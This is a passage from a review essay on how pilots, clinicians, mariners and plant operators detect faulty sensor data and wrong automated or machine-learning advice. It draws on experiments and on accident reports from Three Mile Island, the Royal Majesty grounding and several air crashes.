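*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied 30 instructor pilots who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. A wrong diagnosis is dangerous because stalls caused by ice on the wing and ice on the tail require nearly opposite recoveries. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence.

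The pilots with the updated estimate had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. The display made their trust more responsive to changes in the aid's reliability over time, which Lee and See call temporal specificity.

This is good evidence that pilots can use such an estimate during a demanding task. But if a frozen sensor supplies plausible values, the aid may still report high confidence in a wrong diagnosis, and pilots who have learned to follow the estimate would have less reason to check it.

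### Student pilots with false navigation data

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), 30 student pilots each made three flights in a simulated Cessna. On the first flight, false distances, times and headings led towards the wrong airport. On the second, in poor visibility, the heading led to the wrong one of two parallel runways and the displayed speed was too high. On the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

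All the students appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Durieux and colleagues report average response times, not how many students noticed each fault. The most experienced group responded after 42 seconds on average and the beginners after 52. They call this difference highly significant, but their test result (F = 221.90) is what one gets by comparing the group labels 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times, so it is no evidence that experience made students faster.

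There is better evidence that experience affected what happened next. More experienced students had fewer failures and dangerous outcomes (p = 0.005), and were more likely to radio for help when unsure. They also reported more confidence in GPS, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Students who rated themselves more aware of GPS risks also tended to be more confident in GPS (correlation 0.71), so confidence did not simply reflect ignorance of how GPS can fail.

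The less experienced students showed more behavioural signs of overconfidence. However, a single observer coded these signs as present or absent, and nobody had validated the codes. Some codes were also based on mistakes, such as starting an engine-failure procedure, so they partly describe the same errors that overconfidence seems to explain. Durieux and colleagues treat the codes as exploratory.

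The simulator could not falsify the moving map, which continued to show the aircraft's true position, so a student who followed the map on the first flight would have stayed on course. In a real aircraft, false satellite data would normally shift the position shown on the map too, so the study probably understates how often pilots would be misled.

The third flight has a different problem, because a Cessna measures airspeed from air pressure and a false satellite signal would not make the airspeed read zero. It was sensible for a student to suspect the airspeed instrument, and that explanation matters in accidents with unreliable airspeed. Whatever the cause, the student needed to compare the reading with the standby instrument and the engine gauges.

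### How professionals differ from laboratory novices

Professional pilots obeyed false warnings at least as readily as students follow wrong advice in the laboratory, but usually for a better reason. The students in Skitka's experiment could have checked a gauge before acting without losing anything. A pilot who delays a terrain escape to investigate may hit the ground, so obeying the first false warning is often the right decision.

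The professionals also had more ways to recover. They could ask a controller, look for the runway or choose another kind of approach. Only three of the 26 pilots who broke off their first landing because of the false signal had to break off a second. In the juice factory experiment, most students whose familiar display failed were still failing in the third round. But the pilots had practised alternative approaches for years, while the students had only just learned their task.

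Experience helped pilots less when a false reading was plausible and did not fit a familiar fault. Six of ten licensed pilots turned early when the beacon needle swung without a warning, and the airline crews did not clearly identify the false fuel reading. None of these studies tested professionals and novices on the same task, so the size of any advantage from experience is unknown.

### What expecting trouble does to the results

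The pilots in Smith and colleagues' study knew it was about cyber-attacks, but not which systems would be affected or when. The experimenter explained each attack after the flight. The order of the interview questions suggests that the terrain warning came last. If so, pilots had already heard about two false signals when it sounded, which may be one reason why ten of them landed despite it.

Suppose a pilot sees evidence that is 16 times as likely if a warning is false as if it is true. If the pilot thinks half the warnings in a simulator session are false, the evidence raises the chance that this one is false to 94%. On an ordinary flight where one warning in 1,000 is false, the same evidence raises it to only 1.6%. A pilot who reasons equally well in both settings can therefore conclude that the warning is false in the simulator but true in flight.

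Simulator results may therefore overstate how quickly pilots would recognise a false warning on an ordinary flight and how often they would disregard a true one. Surprise also makes familiar tasks harder. Smith and colleagues cite two studies in which pilots struggled to follow well-known stall procedures when the stall came in unexpected conditions.

Hiding the purpose of a study removes some of this expectation. Gontar and colleagues told their pilots that the experiment concerned cockpit design, and Eymoz and colleagues presented theirs as a standard simulator session. None of the eight crews in the second study realised they were facing a series of attacks, although half had just received a self-study module on the subject. But airline pilots regularly practise failures in simulators, so they are likely to expect some trouble there. A more realistic test would put one false reading into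 an otherwise uneventful session and sometimes follow a false warning with a true one.

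## Experiments with machine-learning aids given bad or unfamiliar inputs

Engineers write the rules for a terrain warning, so a pilot can learn what sets it off. A machine-learning aid gets its rules from thousands of past cases with known outcomes, such as chest X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and an operator often cannot trace a wrong answer to the reading that caused it.

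### How a bad reading becomes a confident answer

A learned model will usually turn any input of the right form into an answer. Suppose a very small model estimates the chance that a pump is about to fail from the temperature T of its bearing, in degrees Celsius:

chance of failure = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × (T − 80))).

The formula gives 50% at 80 °C and 88% at 90 °C. If a sensor fault produces a reading of 130 °C, the formula gives 99.995%, even though every pump in the developers' data ran below 95 °C.

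An operator would notice a reading of 130 °C on a display, but many models combine hundreds of readings, or every pixel of an image, and show only the final percentage. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes this problem on autonomous ships, where software combines data from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors. Operators on shore may have to take over, but they find it hard to understand the system or predict what it will do.

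### Corrupted, unfamiliar and shifting data

A *corrupted* input misrepresents the patient or machine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an aid that predicts a low risk of disease when some of the patient's data are missing. This could happen if the software fills the gap with a normal value. A clinician can catch the error by checking which tests the patient has had.

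An *unfamiliar* input is accurate but unlike the model's training data. Challen and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing eye disease that worked well on scans from one machine but not from another, so its developers had to add a step that made the scans more alike. Repeating the scan would not reveal this error, because nothing is wrong with the scan. The clinician would have to know which machines supplied the training data. According to *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical image models, such failures can occur because a model relies on irrelevant parts of an image that happened to accompany the disease in its training data.

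In a *gradual shift*, the relation between the data and the outcome changes over time. Challen and colleagues cite a model of acute kidney injury that produced more false positives as the condition became less common. Suppose a set of test results meant a 20% risk when the developers built the model. If the condition becomes half as common and nothing else changes, the same results mean a risk of about 11%, but the model still shows 20%. No single patient looks odd, so a clinician cannot detect the shift at the bedside. Somebody has to compare months of predictions with the patients' outcomes.

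### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes on unusual inputs. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the model's price, but only some saw how the model calculated it, such as the $350,000 it added for each bathroom and the $1,000 for each square foot.

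The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it made large errors on apartments with unusual layouts. The researchers invented one apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms alone raised the model's price by $700,000.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's workings, including the $350,000, stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. Seeing the workings of a model with only two inputs helped people predict its output but not correct it. On ordinary apartments, people who had the model made better estimates than people who did not.

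In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a red message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message moved people's estimates further from the model's inflated prices (p < 0.001). People who saw the model's workings again corrected it less when there was no message, but the workings made no significant difference when there was one.

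Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people, so they overlooked the odd layout. That explanation fits all four experiments. However, the message was about as good as a warning can be, because it appeared on both strange apartments and on no ordinary one, and it named the two facts to compare. An automatic detector would sometimes flag ordinary cases, and a vaguer message might do harm, as cyber-attack warnings may have done in Gontar and colleagues' simulator study.

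### Biased predictions and highlighted X-rays

Clinicians know much more about their patients than these volunteers knew about property. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The clinicians saw two cases without a model and six with its predictions, three of which the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

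The clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with each kind of prediction.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from biased predictions by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have removed the harm. The explanations included some fairly plain clues to the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

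Explanations also seem to add little when nobody has biased the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but the further gain was not significant. The study measured overall accuracy, so it provides little evidence about whether explanations help people catch a model's errors.

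Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms and received deliberately wrong suggestions on 12 of them. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

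Dratsch and colleagues scripted the aid's wrong answers, and Jabbour and colleagues biased the model. The patients' data were accurate in both experiments, so a clinician who read the image well could still find the right answer. The readings in Skitka's flight task were also accurate.

### Errors in written explanations

Newer models can produce explanations in sentences, which might be easier to check than a highlighted image. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to read one explanation each, justifying a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short text, and to say whether they saw an error in it. The researchers had put an error into some of the explanations and left the others sound.

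| Explanation | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Important step or fact missing | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People were only 2.5 times as likely to report an error when an explanation left out a fact as when it was sound, so their reports were weak evidence that anything was wrong. This low figure matters most for faulty sensor data. If a gauge freezes, an explanation can describe its reading accurately and without contradiction, and omit only the fact that the reading has not changed for an hour.

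Confident wording cut the odds that people would report an error by about 40%. This figure combines sound and flawed explanations, so confident wording may have raised people's threshold for reporting errors without making them worse at telling good explanations from bad.

### Telling people about a model's limits

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people, a representative sample of the UK public, to each rate a model's predictions about 15 photographs of skin marks, some of which were melanomas. Before the ratings, they warned one group that turning, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the skin was the same. The other groups saw ordinary examples or none.

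The warning had a small effect on how people rated individual predictions but no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. The different introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in how well the individual ratings matched the model's performance. People did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

The set of photographs that people happened to receive explained about 31% of that variation, and Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But the set would explain some of the variation even if nobody had noticed a difference. If everybody gave every prediction a trust rating of 70%, the ratings would be close to the model's accuracy on one set and far from it on another. The trust ratings themselves are a better guide to what people noticed, and the set explained only about 6% of the variation in them.

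The study also did not test whether people who had heard the warning would spot a distorted photograph. The 15 photographs came from the model's ordinary test data.

A tutorial can help people judge their own performance more accurately without improving their decisions. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with a model's advice. Among people who had misjudged their own performance, a tutorial cut the average error in self-assessment by about a third. It made no detectable difference to accuracy on problems where the advice was wrong (estimated effect −1.4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0).

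Knowledge of the task may help more than knowledge of the model. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), testers used a model to help them look for visual defects in video games. When the model described a picture correctly but drew the wrong conclusion about it, testers who also had detailed information about the task did best, though they were right only 54.6% of the time.

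### Showing doubt or withholding the answer

An aid can also show how uncertain it is in each case, as the icing display did for pilots. In an early test with a learned model, Zhang and Kamali (2024, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*) gave people a list of possible labels for each image instead of a single best guess, with longer lists when the model was less certain. These lists were no better than simpler displays on easy images, and sometimes worse, but had some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the lists were short. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing a model's confidence level helped people rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

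However, a model's own confidence is a poor guide to whether its input data are faulty, as the pump example shows. A separate score for how familiar the input is could help. Ventura and colleagues displayed such a score, which they calculated by comparing the model's internal response to a new photograph with its responses to similar training photographs. A melanoma score of 98 out of 100 could appear beside a score of 11 for this measure of reliability. But every participant saw the reliability score, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. Such a score would also miss errors that look plausible, such as a tank gauge frozen at a familiar reading of 1.50 metres.

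A stricter design hides doubtful predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who worked through written cases of patients with respiratory failure. The errors came from the model, and the patient data were again accurate. One group saw all the predictions. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones.

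| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, although they had ticked a box confirming that they understood otherwise. Or the predictions still shown may have drawn their attention to other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 among those who had. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

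The experiment was unusually favorable to withholding, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A system in real use would not have those diagnoses and would show some wrong predictions. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), on language models in medicine, cites evidence that a model can diagnose well and still answer when it should abstain. It separates cases in which a model should ask for more information about the patient from those it should hand to a clinician. Asking is more useful when data are faulty, because a request to repeat a particular blood test tells the clinician what to check.

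### When an aid gets worse

People may also have to notice that a reliable aid has become unreliable. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people each made 30 chess decisions with an aid. For one group, the aid was right 80% of the time in the first 20 decisions and 20% of the time in the last ten. These people chose good moves 70% of the time in the ten decisions before the change, 21% in the first five after it and 33% in the last five.

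The 21% is about what people would have scored by following the aid. Their own first choices, made before seeing the advice, had not become noticeably worse, so they were still following bad advice after the change. They then adjusted somewhat, but only four of the 48 people whose results allowed the comparison returned to 90% of their earlier score. That is a demanding standard, because they had earned the earlier score with the help of good advice that was no longer available. However, a slow shift in the data would be harder to notice than this sudden collapse.

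People can resist wrong advice without recognising that it is wrong. Liu also compared 244 members of the public who judged art with 223 participants in a dermatology study, who had about 15 years' experience on average. In each study, a model gave wrong advice on five of 24 cases. On those cases, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% in art but only from 51% to 44% in dermatology. But when the advice was good, the dermatology participants corrected just 10% of their mistakes, compared with 31% in art. They may have resisted bad advice mainly because they seldom changed their minds.

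The chess experiment shows what happened to people's decisions but not to their trust. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a prototype chatbot that estimates a user's trust from ratings and from whether the user accepts its answers. It then subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness and gives a warning if the gap is too large. In 15 trial sessions, the chatbot's output was corrected in six cases of overtrust, and this narrowed the gap each time. But a human observer supplied the evidence about the system's quality, which nobody has when a sensor fails silently.

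### Whether explanations can expose bad data

An explanation could in principle help an operator spot a bad reading. If an aid shows that it predicts a high risk of lung failure mainly because the oxygen reading is 70%, a nurse can check whether the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves used their model's visible weight of $350,000 per bathroom to work out which apartments it would misprice. They had time and were looking for failures, so explanations may be more useful to people who test a model than to people who use it during a busy shift.

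The main objection to explanations is that they draw on the same data as the advice, so they are not an independent check. An explanation can show that a low oxygen reading led to the prediction, but not that the reading is false. Explanations also take time to read, and the apartment experiments suggest that they can distract people from the odd input.

The strength of this objection depends on what the explanation shows. People saw general rules in the apartment model and highlighted regions of an image in the X-ray aid. Neither explanation gave them a specific reading to compare with another instrument. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against these two kinds of explanation than against one that names a reading, its source and its age.

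The air traffic experiment at Delft offers some support for the more specific kind, because the links in its display helped people find the aircraft with the false position. But that aid used geometry rather than a learned model.

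## What accident investigations found

In the experiments on X-rays and apartment prices, the researchers knew which answers were wrong because they had planned the errors. Accident investigators have to reconstruct what happened from recorders, printouts and interviews. They can show how false readings misled trained people, often when those people's own lives were at stake. But they have no comparison group, and they mostly study events that ended badly.

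### A light that showed the command

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the loop of water that cools the reactor, and a relief valve opened, as designed. When the pressure dropped, the control system sent the valve a signal to close, but the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

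The indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) found that the operators relied on the light and believed the valve had closed. It was still open, and the leak continued for more than two hours. No sensor had failed, but the light was in effect wrongly labelled.

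A second reading, the water level in the pressurizer, misled the operators. The pressurizer is a tank that controls the pressure in the loop, with the valve at its top, and the operators used its water level to judge how much water the reactor had. As the pressure fell, water in the loop began to boil, and the steam pushed liquid up into the pressurizer, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators feared the whole system was filling up, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

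Other instruments pointed to a leak. The trade publication BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe behind the valve, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump that was filling and falling pressure in the loop. The operators could see the temperature and pressure of the cooling water, but no display showed that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

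The commission called the operators' training for serious accidents "greatly deficient". The written procedure for a stuck relief valve contained no warning that the reactor would keep losing water until somebody closed a second valve behind it. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, disagreed with his colleagues about the instruments. He thought the instruments could measure a wide enough range to diagnose the accident, but that the control room displayed only part of that range and the operators misread some of the readings it did show.

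### A cruise ship without its antenna

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Fifty-two minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, course and speed. It marked the estimates as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the marking, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

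The autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned track while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest. At about 22:25 the next evening, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The position error grew by about half a nautical mile an hour on average. The autopilot had an alarm that compared the receiver's position with one the autopilot estimated from course and speed. The NTSB found that the alarm was set to sound if the two differed by more than 200 metres. It did not sound because the receiver was also estimating its position from course and speed, so the two positions agreed.

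The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculated the ship's position from radio transmitters on land and did not share the fault. If the alarm had compared GPS with Loran-C, the average drift would have passed the 200-metre limit in about 13 minutes. Loran-C could be off by a few hundred metres, so a wider limit would have been more practical. Even the widest setting, 990 metres, would have triggered an alarm after about an hour.

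The officers could have made the same comparison, and they also had a radar and lookouts. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* recounts that shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", and the second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. When the captain returned to the bridge and somebody increased the radar's range, the coast of Nantucket appeared about ten miles away. According to the NTSB, inadequate international training standards for officers on ships with such electronic systems contributed to the grounding.

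### A height of minus eight feet

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam at about 1,950 feet when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed minus eight feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used this altimeter and cut both engines to idle, as it would in the last seconds of a normal landing. The autopilot raised the nose to stay on the descent path, and the aircraft slowed.

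The pilots missed a label on their displays showing that the autothrottle had changed to its landing mode. They wanted low power at that moment because they had joined the approach late and had to lose height quickly to reach the descent path. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010) concluded that this manoeuvre "obscured" the change, in the translation quoted in FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut*.

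The right altimeter was working. The airspeed was falling, the nose was rising and the engines stayed at idle after the aircraft reached the descent path. The pilots reacted when the control column shook to warn of a stall, but by then they were only about 150 metres up, according to Payload Asia. Assuming a normal rate of descent, they had one and a half to two minutes before that to notice. The aircraft crashed a kilometre short of the runway, killing nine people.

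The investigators also found that the approach was still unstable at 1,000 feet, where the airline's rules required the pilots to abandon it. Following that rule would probably have prevented the crash, even if the pilots did not understand the altimeter fault. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation into accident of TK1951*, found that their manuals and training did not explain that the autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying the aircraft. A pilot who saw the left altimeter fail could reasonably have thought that the working one on the right was enough.

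### Airspeed lost over the Atlantic

Air France 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet on the night of 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight computers rejected the conflicting airspeed readings and disconnected the autopilot, an obvious failure in Bainbridge's terms, and the pilots had to fly by hand.

The speed readings came back within about a minute. By then the pilot at the controls had raised the nose, and the aircraft was climbing and losing speed. It stalled and fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

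The pilots could still see the nose angle, the engine power and the altitude, which soon began to drop very fast. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. But the bars that show pilots how to steer gave poor guidance. They disappeared and reappeared several times, and sometimes showed a nose-up command, according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident agency.

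The stall warning also became misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the airflow data as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose enough for the computers to accept the data again, and the warning returned. A pilot who judged each action by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

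The BEA found that the two co-pilots had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed. Their training still met regulatory standards. Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had shortcomings, and work to replace them had begun two days before the crash.

### One angle sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wings seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 reported too steep an angle just after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it back up, until they lost control. The aircraft crashed about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

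The other pilot's instruments, which used the second sensor, showed normal values. A wheel beside the pilots' seats turned whenever the tail moved. Pilots also had a checklist for a tail that moves by itself, in which they cut the power to its motor with two switches. But the same false angle set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and height readings disagree, and those problems had their own checklists.

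Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a sudden movement within three seconds, and did not examine what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's KNKT found that these assumptions were wrong. The malfunction led to events that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve", according to the report as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

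On 10 March 2019, the left angle sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed immediately after take-off from Addis Ababa. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. Boeing and the US regulator had already told airlines about the danger and the checklist. The pilots used the two switches to cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail stopped them from moving it back with the hand wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

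### The cases side by side

| | What the instruments reported | What the automation did | Evidence within reach | Time | What the operators had learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | A close command, which looked like a closed valve | Informed the operators, who then cut the emergency water | Hot drain pipe, filling sump, falling pressure | Over 2 hours | Normal running, but little about small leaks |
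| Royal Majesty | An estimated position that looked like a measured one | Acted: steered the ship by the estimate | Loran-C, radar, lookouts | About 33 hours | Poor training standards for electronic bridges |
| Turkish 1951 | −8 feet at a height of about 1,950 | Acted: cut the engines to idle | Right altimeter, airspeed, engine power | 1½ to 2 minutes | Not which altimeter the autothrottle used |
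| Air France 447 | Airspeeds that disagreed | Stopped flying the aircraft, then gave intermittent advice | Nose angle, engine power, altitude, stall warning | Under 4½ minutes | No hand-flying at high altitude |
| Lion Air 610 | Too steep an angle, from one sensor | Acted: pushed the nose down repeatedly | Second pilot's instruments, moving wheel | About 13 minutes from take-off | Nothing about MCAS |
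| Ethiopian 302 | Too steep an angle, from one sensor | Acted: pushed the nose down repeatedly | Second pilot's instruments, moving wheel | 6 minutes from take-off | A warning and a checklist, after Lion Air |

The crews failed at different tasks. On the Royal Majesty and the Turkish aircraft, nobody noticed a problem until it was too late, or nearly so. At Three Mile Island and on Air France 447 and Lion Air 610, the crews knew almost at once that something was wrong but could not work out what. The Ethiopian pilots chose the right switches but could not complete the recovery.

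These differences affect what would have helped. An alarm that compared GPS with Loran-C would probably have prevented the Royal Majesty's grounding. At Three Mile Island, where about a hundred alarms were already active, a light showing the valve's actual position would have helped the operators more than another alarm. The false light was itself a silent fault, and it was harder to detect among so many alarms because it seemed to rule out the right explanation.

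Extra time helps operators much more when they already know there is a problem. The Royal Majesty's officers had by far the most time to find the error, but they didn't use it because nothing prompted them to look. The Turkish Airlines pilots did respond to the stall warning, and might well have recovered if it had come a few thousand feet higher.

It also matters whether operators neglected a check or had no way of knowing they needed it. The ship's officers knew they had Loran-C and radar, so comparing positions every hour could have caught the error. The Lion Air pilots could not check MCAS because they had never heard of it. This made their task harder, but not impossible. On the evening before the crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the two switches and landed safely. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but an extra pilot travelling in the cockpit helped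 them.

In most of these cases the automation acted on the false data instead of advising a person. The MAX pilots had to hold the nose up by force while they looked for the cause, and every activation of MCAS made this harder. For such systems, a quick and well-known way to disconnect the automation may help operators more than a good explanation of what it is doing.

### Two crews that regained control

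On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when the crew saw a low-airspeed message. The speed display then showed the aircraft near its upper and lower speed limits at the same time. The aircraft pitched up by itself and climbed to about 41,000 feet, while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots and the stall warning sounded.

The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The autothrottle increased power, so the captain pulled the levers back. The aircraft pitched up again and climbed another 2,000 feet. The crew later tried the left and right autopilots, found that neither behaved properly, and flew back to Perth by hand.

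The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007) reports that the false data came from a unit with several accelerometers, which are sensors that measure changes in motion. One had failed in 2001, and the unit had stopped using it. When another failed in 2005, a software error caused the unit to use the first one's readings again. The unit had spare sensors so that it could keep working after such failures, and the crew could not have discovered the cause in flight. The RVS Group's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control* records that the US regulator later ordered airlines to replace the software.

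The crew recovered without locating the fault. They took control away from the systems that were using the data and flew by nose angle and engine power. Their advantages over the Turkish crew included about seven miles of altitude and a display showing a contradiction that was hard to overlook. One recovery is not enough to tell how much these advantages mattered compared with the captain's skill.

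Qantas flight 72 had a related fault on 7 October 2008. One of the three units supplying air data to the Airbus A330 began sending false spikes in all its readings. The flight computers compared data from the three units, but one pattern of spikes in the angle-of-attack readings got through their filter. Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers pitched the aircraft down from 37,000 feet. The crew regained control and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia, but the sudden movement injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011). Even a crew that responds well may be too late to prevent harm when automation can act within a second.

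### An altimeter that read low over Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people in the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a route with a maximum height of 200 feet. Its barometric altimeter, which calculates height from air pressure, showed 200 feet, but the helicopter was actually nearly 100 feet higher (Brotak, 2026, *Fatal Discrepancy*, citing the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*).

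At its maximum height, the route passed only 75 feet below the path of aircraft landing on that runway, according to AIN (2025). The altimeter's error alone was enough to eliminate this separation. The helicopter also had a radio altimeter, which indicated 278 feet at the time of the collision. The two readings differed by nearly 80 feet, but to notice this, the pilots would have had to compare them at night while wearing night vision goggles and looking for other aircraft.

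The pilots had little reason to check their altimeter against the correct instrument nearby. Investigators found faulty altimeters in three other Black Hawks in the same unit, as AvBrief's *DCA Black Hawk Altimeter Read Low* reports, and the Army had not warned its pilots about such errors. In both this case and the Turkish one, the fault triggered no warning, a correct instrument was nearby, and the pilots lacked information that would have made them look at it.

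The altimeter was one of many factors in the accident, along with the route's design and the controllers' workload. A better cross-check might have prevented this collision, but the route would still have been unsafe, because even a helicopter at a true height of 200 feet would have passed dangerously close to the airliner.

### Clues that look plain afterwards

The operators at Three Mile Island were used to a hot drain pipe because a valve had been leaking into it for some time. The hot pipe looks like an obvious sign of an open valve to readers of an accident report because they already know which instrument was wrong. Suppose the pipe is hot on nine ordinary days out of ten and always hot when the valve sticks open. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so a hot pipe is very weak evidence that the valve is stuck open. The pipe's exact temperature would have been more useful,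 but only if the operators knew how hot the leak alone could make it.

A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island told the Kemeny Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Inspectors found many instruments out of calibration. With so many lit alarms and inaccurate instruments, operators had good reason to blame a strange reading on the instrument.

Investigators cannot judge whether a clue was obvious at the time without knowing how often it appears when nothing is wrong. Accident reports seldom give this figure. Investigators can establish that a correct reading was on the panel, but this does not establish that a competent operator should have acted on it.

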